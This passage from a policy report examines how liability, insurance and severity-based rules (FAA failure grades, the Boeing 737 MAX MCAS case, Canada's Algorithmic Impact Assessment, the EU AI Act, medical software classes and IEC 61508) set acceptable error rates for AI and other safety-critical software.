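If the same fault instead destroys the patient's hearing in one ear, the company learns just as much from the 23 people injured, but none of them can get their hearing back. A supervised trial of 3,000 consenting patients would have had a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once, with about three injuries on average. Trials therefore also harm people, but fewer of them, and only those who have agreed to the risk. A trial of that size would almost always miss a fault that affects one patient in 100,000, so monitoring after release is still necessary.

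### Putting a price on a life

An obvious objection to the claim that payment falls short is that public authorities routinely put a price on deaths. A transport agency uses a value of a statistical life to decide whether a crash barrier is worth building. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would spend $10 million to prevent one expected death, so economists put the value at $10 million. Courts also award money for deaths. If a death has a price, a company that pays it arguably owes nothing more.

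The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay in advance to avoid a small risk of death. A value of $10 million does not mean that anyone would accept that sum to die, and a person who has died cannot be paid. Most of the money from court awards after a death goes to the family. Agencies use the figure to decide how much to spend on prevention, which is the use premise 3 refers to.

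The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that no precaution against irreversible harm is too expensive. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, a test that costs $50 million for each death it prevents is a poor use of money when the same sum could save more people elsewhere.

Liability can also be a weaker deterrent when a court awards less for a death than the agency's figure. Suppose a device has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone each year, and the maker could remove the risk for $5,000 a year. At $10 million per life, the precaution is worth $10,000 a year. If a court would award the family only $2 million, the precaution saves the maker only $2,000 a year in expected damages, so the maker leaves the risk in place.

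### Insurance and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance is the natural remedy when a company has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. If the company in the earlier example had to insure itself for the full $100 million, a fair premium would be $1 million a year without the precaution and $100,000 with it. The $900,000 saving would give the company ample reason to spend $300,000 on the precaution.

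Liability insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken precautions. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the company saves nothing by being careful. The company may even have less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer pays for accidents that would have cost the company its assets. Shavell (2005) draws this distinction in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* and adds that requiring insurance can shut out people with little money whose activities would do more good than harm.

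Insurers can price cover for young drivers because they have records of many crashes. New surgical software has no such record, so an insurer would have to examine and test it before offering cover. Compulsory insurance might then be a good way to have private companies carry out testing before release, but it would not replace that testing.

In a more ambitious proposal, the law professor Gabriel Weil would apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI systems, making developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. He would also add punitive damages, meaning damages above the victim's loss. When a system causes a modest harm and the same conduct also risked a catastrophe that no court could remedy, the developer would pay for that risk too. This would give developers a financial reason to reduce the risk before a catastrophe happens.

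This is a serious challenge to premise 3, since it would let liability act in advance. It also needs facts that may be hard to establish. Suppose the conduct that creates a 1% yearly chance of the $100 million accident also creates a 10% yearly chance of a small one. To charge the company for the $1 million of expected harm from the large accident, a court would have to add $10 million to the damages for each small one. It would have to estimate the probability of an event that had not happened, and the company could pay only half the bill. (Weil also favours requiring insurance, which returns to the insurer's problem of judging the risk.)

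Punitive damages can in principle make up for victims who never sue. Under Shavell's rule, if an injurer pays for only a fraction *q* of the harms it causes, damages should be 1/*q* times the harm. If victims win one time in four, each winner should receive four times the loss. But this multiplier makes limited assets a bigger obstacle to deterrence, because a company would need $400 million to pay the damages for a $100 million harm.

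Payment and later correction might be enough when the developer is wealthy and its errors are easy to trace. They are least convincing when the company is small, the fault is hard to see and the harm is permanent, as is fairly common in medical software.

### What liability does well

Patients and their families often notice harm that no official would hear about, and a right to damages gives them a reason to come forward. Regulators know less about a product than its maker does. Partly for that reason, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, favours using liability and regulation together.

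Strict liability can also limit how widely a company sells a product. Suppose that, even with every reasonable precaution, a device injures one patient in 50,000 and each injury does $5 million of harm. Each use carries $100 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the maker has to pay for every injury, so it will add about $100 to its price, and hospitals will avoid using the device on patients who would gain less than that. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, so a careful maker pays nothing and its price leaves out the expected harm.

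Liability is an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Ordinary insurance would support injured people for less, so the main justification for liability has to be that it makes companies more careful.

### Medical AI in the courts

American law gives developers of medical AI fairly little reason to be careful. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) concluded from earlier cases that doctors would probably bear the burden of AI errors. A doctor who follows a system's advice in good faith can still be liable if the treatment falls below the standard of care, which is what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. Courts and legislatures had been reluctant to hold software developers liable, partly to encourage innovation. In many places, a patient suing over a bad design also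 has to show that a workable alternative existed.

One court dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient could not show how the robot's error messages and failure had caused his injuries. But another court upheld a jury's award against a developer whose software made a catheter keep burning heart tissue.

Similar questions were still open when surgeons and a legal scholar wrote *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues ask whether a surgeon is negligent for following a flawed recommendation, or for ignoring one that was better than the surgeon's own judgement.

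Harm from the worst products may be the hardest to prove. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), the law professor Michelle Mello suggests that a poor, opaque system is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque system caused the injury. If she is right, a developer can lower its legal risk by making its product harder to examine. Hospitals can insist on contracts that make developers carry a fair share of the liability, but Mello notes that developers' disclaimers can shift it to hospitals.

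A no-fault fund would let injured patients claim compensation without proving exactly what went wrong. Maliha and colleagues point to programmes in Florida and Virginia for babies injured at birth and to a federal one for vaccine injuries. For AI, developers and hospitals could pay a fee for each patient affected by a system. But if a careful developer pays the same fee as a careless one, the fund gives neither a reason to improve.

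In January 2026, Law360's page on *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, one of the best-known cases, listed a preview of a coming wave of lawsuits over AI in health care. Two of the pending cases concern the TruDi device. In the Lokken case, which began in 2023, the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth, an American insurer, unreasonably used an AI program called nH Predict to refuse payment for care after a hospital stay, and that some patients got worse or died as a result.

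In February 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead. Patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, normally have to finish its appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. The judge waived the requirement on the grounds that they had suffered irreparable injury and that more appeals would be futile, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Only two of the seven state-law claims listed in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) survived, because federal Medicare law displaces many state claims and these two required the court to decide only whether the insurer had kept to its own agreements. The judge had not decided whether the program was at fault.

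UnitedHealth replied with 23 defences. *Insurer Lessons From 1st Wave Of GenAI Coverage Rulings* (Polster and Lentini, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a significant amount of internal evidence, which patients could hardly have obtained without a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs could sue as a group. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about how to measure the loss. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) defends a method based on the extra amount customers paid for their plans because they did not know how the insurer used nH Predict. A court could order a full refund of that money, but the refund would do nothing for a patient who died without the care.

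## How severity and probability together set the acceptable error rate

Where the threat of damages is too weak to make companies careful, someone has to decide before release how often a system may go wrong. Under Premise 4, this limit should depend on the severity of the harm. Ordinary cost-benefit arithmetic leads to the same conclusion without any special principle about severe harm.

### The basic rule

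The usual way to combine the probability of a harm with its severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. Suppose each use of a system brings an average benefit B, and an error that costs S happens with probability p. The average gain from each use is

B − (p × S)

and the system is worth using only if this is above zero, which means

p < B / S

Suppose an airline's chatbot saves $3 of staff time per question, and a wrong answer costs a customer $600. The chatbot is worth using if it gives fewer than one wrong answer in 200. Now suppose software guiding a surgeon saves $600 of operating time, and an error blinds the patient. If economists price blindness as they do death and arrive at $6 million, the software is worth using only if it blinds fewer than one patient in 10,000. At an error rate of one in 200, it would do $30,000 of expected harm per operation to save $600.

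If S grows 1,000-fold and B stays the same, the acceptable error rate falls 1,000-fold. In practice the limit often falls more slowly, because high-stakes systems also tend to be more useful. Here the harm is 10,000 times worse but the limit is only 50 times lower, since the surgical software is worth 200 times as much per use. B also includes any harm the system prevents. B/S is only the break-even point, so a maker who can cheaply reduce errors further should still do so.

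The p in the rule is the probability of harm. If a fraction c of wrong outputs gets past the checks, the limit on the system itself is

P(wrong output) < B / (c × S)

If surgeons notice nine in ten wrong displays in time, the software can be wrong once in 1,000 operations. If they notice only half, the limit is once in 5,000. So anyone who overestimates how many wrong displays surgeons notice in time will set the software's error limit too high.

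### How aviation grades failures

Aircraft regulators have used a version of this rule for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, sorts the possible failures of an airliner's systems into five grades of severity and requires more severe failures to be less likely. The table takes the grades from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on one accepted way to meet the regulations. The last column applies the limits to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 planes that each fly 60,000 hours.

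| Grade | Effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Failures to expect in the fleet's lifetime at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a broken entertainment screen | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the pilots, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 600 |
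| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, pilots too overloaded to be relied on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 6 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | 1 in 1 billion | 0.06 |

The FAA also describes the limits in words. A minor failure may happen to every plane during its life, and a major one to some of them. A hazardous failure may happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet. A catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that engineers do not expect it to happen at all.

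British regulators arrived at one in a billion flight hours when they certified Concorde in the 1960s and 1970s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so they wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so they assumed that a plane had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total. The FAA has kept the figure because planes built to it have proved acceptably safe.

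The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours fits the B/S rule fairly well, though nobody derived it from the value of a life. A crash that kills 180 people costs $1.8 billion at $10 million per life, so the expected loss at that limit is $1.80 per flight hour. At their own limits, a hazardous failure that does $20 million of harm and a major failure that does $200,000 of harm each have an expected loss of $2 per flight hour. These severities are rough guesses, and other reasonable ones would match less neatly. For example, a failure that kills only two people also counts as catastrophic, so its limit is much stricter than the rule suggests.

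One FAA requirement applies regardless of probability. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and no such failure may be catastrophic. A plane therefore needs a backup for any part whose failure could destroy it, even if the maker calculates that the part will almost never fail.

An aircraft maker may count on pilots to deal with a failure if they can do so without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. A failure that would otherwise be catastrophic can then receive a lower severity grade.

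### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had. Tests showed that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the plane was already flying at a high angle of attack, meaning a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS followed fixed rules and had not learned from data as AI systems do.

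The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked. It pushed the plane's nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the angle of attack passed a threshold. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from either one was enough to trigger MCAS. If the pilots raised the nose with their switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

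Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns. It later extended the software to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement (Bellamy, 2019). The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator after the change and kept the same hazard grades.

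Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. It graded another MCAS failure, in a less usual part of the plane's flight range, as hazardous, which required a probability of one in 10 million per hour. Boeing met that figure by multiplying the probability of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the plane would be flying in that part of its range. This allowed the system itself to fail once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and was not meant for this purpose.

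The major grade depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, correct it at once and follow the procedure they had memorised. Boeing tested this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. The tests therefore left out the fault's other effects, including warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and a shaking control column that warns of a stall.

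The assumption was also that pilots would take one second to recognise the fault and three to react, during which the stabiliser would move a little over one degree. These times came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these times and cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer, even with faults they expected. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so pilots who took nine seconds instead of four would face more than twice the movement.

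### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a bad sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS, so the crew did not understand what was happening, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the plane was diving. The captain cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta.

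The captain's written report mentioned neither the stabiliser nor the shaking column. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how an engineer then worked on the airspeed and altitude warnings and released the plane. The next day it took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

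In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on cutting power to the stabiliser if a bad sensor reading pushed the nose down. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gave a reading 59 degrees higher than its twin, and MCAS switched on. The recorded data suggest that the crew did cut the power, but the stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The power apparently came back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, which brought the total for the two crashes to 346.

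### A grade that was too low

Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were "incorrect and inconsistent" with the major grade, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. They also found that the major grade did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously, a finding AirInsight reproduces. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' reactions.

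Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause of the second crash as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2023) objected that their report paid too little attention to human performance. Both accounts weaken the case for the grade, which assumed that pilots would perform well.

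A catastrophic grade would have cut the allowed probability by a factor of 10,000. The rule against single failures would also have applied, so Boeing could hardly have let one sensor trigger MCAS.

An unwanted activation could destroy the plane unless the pilots stopped it, so grading the fault as major made sense only if they almost always would. On the rough values used earlier, a fault that can do $1.8 billion of harm does $200,000 on average only if pilots fail to stop it no more than once in 9,000 times. The NTSB describes three flights with this fault. Two crashed, and on the other a third pilot was there to help the crew. The sample is biased, since investigators look hardest at crashes. But for one in 9,000 to be right, pilots would have to have stopped thousands of other activations.

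Setting the severity S too low by some factor makes the allowed error rate too high by the same factor. Suppose a hospital sets S for its surgical software at $60,000, the cost of a second operation, when the real harm is blindness. The B/S rule then allows one error in 100 operations. At that rate, the expected harm from blindness is $60,000 per operation, 100 times the benefit.

Grading every aircraft failure as if nobody would catch it would avoid this but be too strict, because many faults would crash a plane if the pilots ignored them. The NTSB instead recommended that manufacturers who rely on pilots' reactions consider every alert that a fault could set off. The FAA still lets manufacturers count on pilots, but its 2024 revision tells them to consider what information pilots have, how complex the required action is and how long pilots take to respond.

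AI failures are probably harder to grade, and rules for AI and medical devices also depend on severity grades. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, often rated the severity of the same incident differently because they lacked information. The curators were rating past harm, while regulators have to grade harm before it happens.

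Because estimates of the probability of AI harms are also scarce, Vei and colleagues propose ranking harms by severity without giving them numerical values. A ranking can help an agency decide which problem to deal with first, but it cannot set an error limit, because the B/S rule requires a figure for how many times worse one harm is than another.

### Does severe harm deserve extra weight?

Under the B/S rule, a harm that is 1,000 times worse gets a limit 1,000 times lower if the benefit is the same. Some people would set a stricter limit, such as one 5,000 times lower. They can point out that small probabilities are hard to estimate, that the people at risk have not consented, and that catastrophes are especially bad.

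A possible mistake in a risk calculation matters much more when the acceptable probability of error is tiny, which is mainly when the harm is severe. Suppose an engineer calculates that a part will fail catastrophically once in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a mistake and the true rate is once in 10,000 hours. The average rate is then about once in a million hours, 1,000 times the engineer's figure. If a chatbot seems to be wrong once in 200 answers, with a 1% chance that the true rate is one in 20, the average rises only to about one in 183.

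This is a strong argument for strict standards, and it supports the rule against single failures. A designer may be wrong about how often a sensor fails, and a second sensor protects against that mistake unless both fail for the same reason. But the argument justifies only correcting the estimated probability p, not giving extra weight to the severity S. Nor does it justify replacing the average probability with the worst one imaginable, since the system's benefits are uncertain too.

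The argument from consent is harder to fit into the rule, because expected loss adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In the surgical example, the hospital saves $600 and the patient bears the risk of going blind. A patient might reasonably accept a 1-in-10,000 risk if the hospital passed on the saving, but would have no reason to accept it if the hospital kept the money. Robert Goodin's objection to using compensation to justify a loss in advance is even stronger when the victim gets no compensation.

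One reply is that people who bear a small risk from one system gain from many others, so everyone comes out ahead over a lifetime. This is plausible for airline passengers, but much less so if the same people bear most of the risk each time, as they would if face recognition software mistook members of one group for suspects more often than members of other groups. A lack of consent can also make minor harms unfair, so the argument from consent supports limiting the risk to any one person more than it supports giving severe harm extra weight in general.

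Many people also think that an accident that kills 300 is worse than 300 accidents that each kill one. Cass Sunstein's principle of special precautions against catastrophes reflects a similar concern. One reason is that a disaster does further damage. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and losing most of a town's doctors in one accident does more harm than the same number of deaths scattered across a country. These further harms belong in S, and including them lowers the limit without changing the rule.

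Once S includes these costs, giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents can mean that more people die. Suppose a regulator counts each such death as three, and so pays up to $30 million to prevent one, against $10 million for other deaths. At those prices, $300 million spent on preventing large accidents saves 10 people, when it could have saved 30 people elsewhere who have just as much to lose.

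This reply assumes that the money saved would go where it saves the most lives, but an airline that omits a second sensor does not give the savings to a hospital. The reply is much stronger for a public health service, which might have to choose between more software safeguards and more nurses.

A rule based on severity alone would forbid almost everything, including driving and routine operations, since both can kill. It would also give no guidance on the surgical software, because a surgeon can blind a patient with or without it, and choosing between the two requires comparing how often that happens. The FAA's rule against single failures comes closer than most to ignoring probability, but even it exempts failures so physically implausible that nobody expects them ever to happen.

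## How existing rules grade AI systems by severity

Regulators usually sort AI systems into a few grades and attach duties to each. They rarely set a numerical error limit like the FAA's for aircraft. Canada's federal government includes reversibility in its grades, so its rules show how officials apply Premise 4.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in 2019, governs software that federal departments use in administrative decisions. These are decisions that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to admit a traveller, pay a benefit or approve a drug for sale. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions must comply, though not the tax agency or the armed forces. The directive covers simple rule-based programs as well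 as AI. It applies even if the software only summarises a file for the officer who decides.

A department has to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it begins designing a system and again before it starts using the system. It publishes the final result. The answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four levels. The table combines the current score ranges from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* with the descriptions and duties in the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood until June 2025.

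| Level | Share of the maximum score | Usual effects of the decisions | Review by outside experts | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | "reversible and brief" | None | The software may | Nobody in particular |
| II | 26–50% | "likely reversible and short-term" | At least one expert | The software may | Nobody in particular |
| III | 51–75% | "difficult to reverse" and ongoing | At least one expert | A person | The department's most senior official |
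| IV | 76–100% | "irreversible and perpetual" | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers |

Other duties increased with the level. From Level II, departments had to tell people that software was involved in the decision and study how the system might affect different groups. At Level IV, they had to train staff repeatedly and have a way to check that they had finished the training.

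The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as more openness about systems and their effects, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. An earlier draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the scale from reversible to irreversible, as well as the requirements that a human make the final decision from Level III up and that the Treasury Board approve Level IV systems. It also proposed that people be able to override the software at every level and that departments record complaints and overrides. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which reflects the newer rules, still requires review by one expert at Levels II and III, and at least two independent reports at Level IV.

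The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now gives reversibility a smaller place in its description of the levels. A 2024 edition distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. The May 2026 edition lists those two factors alongside the setting in which the system operates and the risks of its data. The newer wording is closer to how the scoring works.

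### Adding up the points

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including who the clients are | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact, including reversibility and duration | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

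A system that scores the maximum on all 20 impact questions and zero elsewhere gets 52 of 169 points, or 31%, which is only Level II. Level IV starts at 76%, or 129 points, so that system would need another 77 points from the other five areas to reach it. A system with no impact points and the maximum everywhere else scores 69% and reaches Level III.

Suppose a department builds software to reject urgent applications from people who need to enter Canada to escape danger. A wrong refusal could be fatal. The system gets all 52 points for impact and all 8 for the type of decision. It gets only 20 of the other 109 points because its rules are simple and it uses little data. Its total of 80 points, or 47% of the maximum, puts it at Level II. Under the duties in the first table, the software could refuse people without an officer reviewing the case.

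The impact questions also cover privacy, dignity, economic interests and the environment. A decision that can kill somebody but does not affect the environment would presumably lose points on the environmental questions, and so score even less than the 52 in that example.

The underlying problem is that Canada's questionnaire adds risks, while the B/S rule multiplies probability by severity. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is a million times stricter than its limit for a minor one. In Canada, the worst impact scores 52 points more than a trivial one, which is slightly less than the questions about data are worth. A low score for data can therefore cancel out a high score for harm. The *HALF* method for testing language models has the same weakness.

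Using the total is reasonable in some ways. Points for data and algorithms partly reflect how likely the system is to be wrong, which matters as much as severity does. Scores in the different areas also tend to rise together, because a system that decides on asylum, for example, will usually hold sensitive personal data and deal with vulnerable people. The border software example, with only 20 points from four areas, may therefore be unusual. But a safety rule has to work in unusual cases too, and the scoring gives a department in this position no reason to treat its system as Level IV.

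A simple repair would be to place a system at Level III or higher whenever a department answers that a wrong decision could cause death, permanent injury or a long loss of liberty, whatever its other answers. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier for AI agents similarly classes each action by its worst effect. The drawback would be more reviews of systems that almost never go wrong. That seems acceptable for Level III, where the main additions are a human decision and a senior official's approval, but less so for Level IV, which sends the system to a committee of ministers.

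### Unknown answers and credit for safeguards

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This may keep a first assessment from blocking a project over details that nobody has settled yet. But a department that has not studied whether a decision can be reversed then gets a lower score than one that has found that it cannot. Waghmare and Sufi chose the opposite default and gave any action their software did not recognise the strictest class. Their default suits irreversible harm better, because a department that learns the true answer after a death can no longer prevent it.

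Departments can also lower their risk score by reporting safeguards. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover topics such as consultation, data quality, privacy and appeals. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) takes 15% off its risk score. Fewer points earn no reduction.

| Risk points | Safeguard points | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 61 | 96 (57%) | III |
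| 96 | 62 | 81.6 (48%) | II |
| 140 | 61 | 140 (83%) | IV |
| 140 | 62 | 119 (70%) | III |

One more safeguard point can therefore remove the duty to have a person make the final decision. Some credit is justified, because a department with 62 points has taken most of the available precautions, but the credit doesn't depend on the kind of harm. An audit trail and an appeal process help a lot when someone wrongly loses a benefit, because the mistake can be found and the money paid back, but they do very little for a person whom a wrong refusal sent back into danger. Credit for appeals makes sense for compensable harms but should probably not apply to irreversible ones.

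In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a department describes machine-learning software that sorts a backlog of benefit claims awaiting recalculation. The software closes recalculations that would make no difference to the claimant and puts those likely to change a benefit first. It scored 30 points, which placed it in Level I, a low grade.

The grade looks right for most errors, since the government can pay missing money later. But when the software wrongly closes a claim, nothing prompts the claimant to complain, just as nothing prompts a patient to question a scan that wrongly comes back clear. The harm stays reversible only if somebody finds the error, so random checks of closed claims would matter more than an appeal process.

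### Reversibility in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, grades systems mainly by their use. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because their use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure, essential services, policing, border control and the courts. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test their systems, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

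When the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it weighs the factors in Article 7(2), including the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. The Commission may not treat an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

This definition of irreversibility is much wider than the one in this report. A broken wrist that heals in six weeks is still damage to health, so the Commission could not call the outcome easily reversible. The wide definition stops a company from arguing that its software is harmless because anyone it wrongly refuses can appeal. But nearly every use that the Commission might add threatens health, safety or rights in some way, so reversibility can do little to help rank the candidates.

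Irreversibility appears again in Article 3(49), which defines the serious incidents that developers must report to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible.

The irreversibility condition could leave some serious power cuts unreported. If a forecasting error left a city without electricity for two days and the grid then recovered completely, the disruption would be serious but reversible. The developer would have to report it if someone died or the cut caused serious damage, but perhaps not if hospitals' generators held out and people suffered nothing worse than cold. Regulators would probably learn more if they heard about that near miss than if they waited for a blackout with deaths. Requiring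 irreversibility makes sense for deciding which systems need strict testing in advance, but severity alone would be a better test for incident reports, because their purpose is to prevent the next accident.

These duties will apply later than lawmakers first planned. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted the law's first substantive amendments on 29 June 2026, after the European Parliament had endorsed them. The amendments move the start of the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives a new date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety check. Until the duties apply, the high-risk grade has little practical effect.

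### Medical software

Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment normally falls in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if the decisions it informs could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III, the highest class, if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Makers can certify most class I software themselves. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body has to check the product, and makers of class III software generally have to run clinical studies.

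Taken literally, Rule 11 would put a lot of software in class III, because almost any medical decision can kill someone in rare circumstances. EU guidance avoids this with a matrix that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published in 2014. The matrix grades software from I to IV by how ill the patient is and how much the software contributes to the decision.

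| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software guides the next steps in care | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

The guidance reserves class III for software used to diagnose or treat patients in critical condition. Software that diagnoses a stroke would be in class III, while software that gives a doctor background information about the same stroke would be two grades lower.

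The two-grade difference is based on the assumption that doctors will notice when the information they receive is wrong. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots when it graded MCAS. The matrix is safer than Boeing's calculation because a doctor reading background information usually has more time than a pilot in a dive. But the grade is the same whether the doctor has an afternoon to think or only four minutes, which may be too little time to catch an error.

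In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional check the basis for its advice rather than rely mainly on the software. The exemption does not depend on how severe a mistake could be. The FDA's 2022 guidance took severity into account indirectly, by treating software for urgent decisions as a device on the grounds that a doctor would not have time to check its advice.

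The FDA revised that guidance in January 2026. Previously, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of several options fell outside the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible for a condition with one standard treatment, where extra options would be unnecessary. But it relies more on the doctor to spot a wrong recommendation without alternatives to compare it with.

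### Industrial control

Engineers who protect chemical plants and other industrial sites grade the safeguard rather than the system that might fail. The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels for electronic safety equipment, such as a switch that shuts off a pump when the pressure gets too high. At Level 1, equipment that acts only occasionally must fail dangerously in fewer than one in 10 of the cases where it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the limit at Level 4 is one in 10,000.

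Suppose AI software controls the pumps at a plant and would overfill a pressurised tank once in 10 years. A burst tank could kill several workers, so the owner decides that it should happen no more than once in 50,000 years. The required limit is

P(shut-off fails when needed) = tolerable accident rate ÷ rate of controller errors

which is (1/50,000) ÷ (1/10), or one in 5,000. That calls for a Level 3 shut-off switch. If an update to the AI makes it overfill the tank once a year, the limit becomes one in 50,000, and the owner needs a Level 4 switch.

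So the grade depends on both the severity of the accident and the reliability of the AI, as in the B/S rule. If the switch works independently of the AI, nobody has to prove that the AI is almost perfect. This is a big advantage where a simple physical limit, such as a maximum pressure, defines danger. Doctors and judges have no such switch, because no simple sensor can detect a wrong diagnosis or an innocent suspect.

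### High-impact AI in American federal agencies

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget set rules for the federal government's own AI in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum has a single grade, "high-impact", for AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to meet minimum requirements for this kind of AI, including tests before use, an assessment of its effects, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement.

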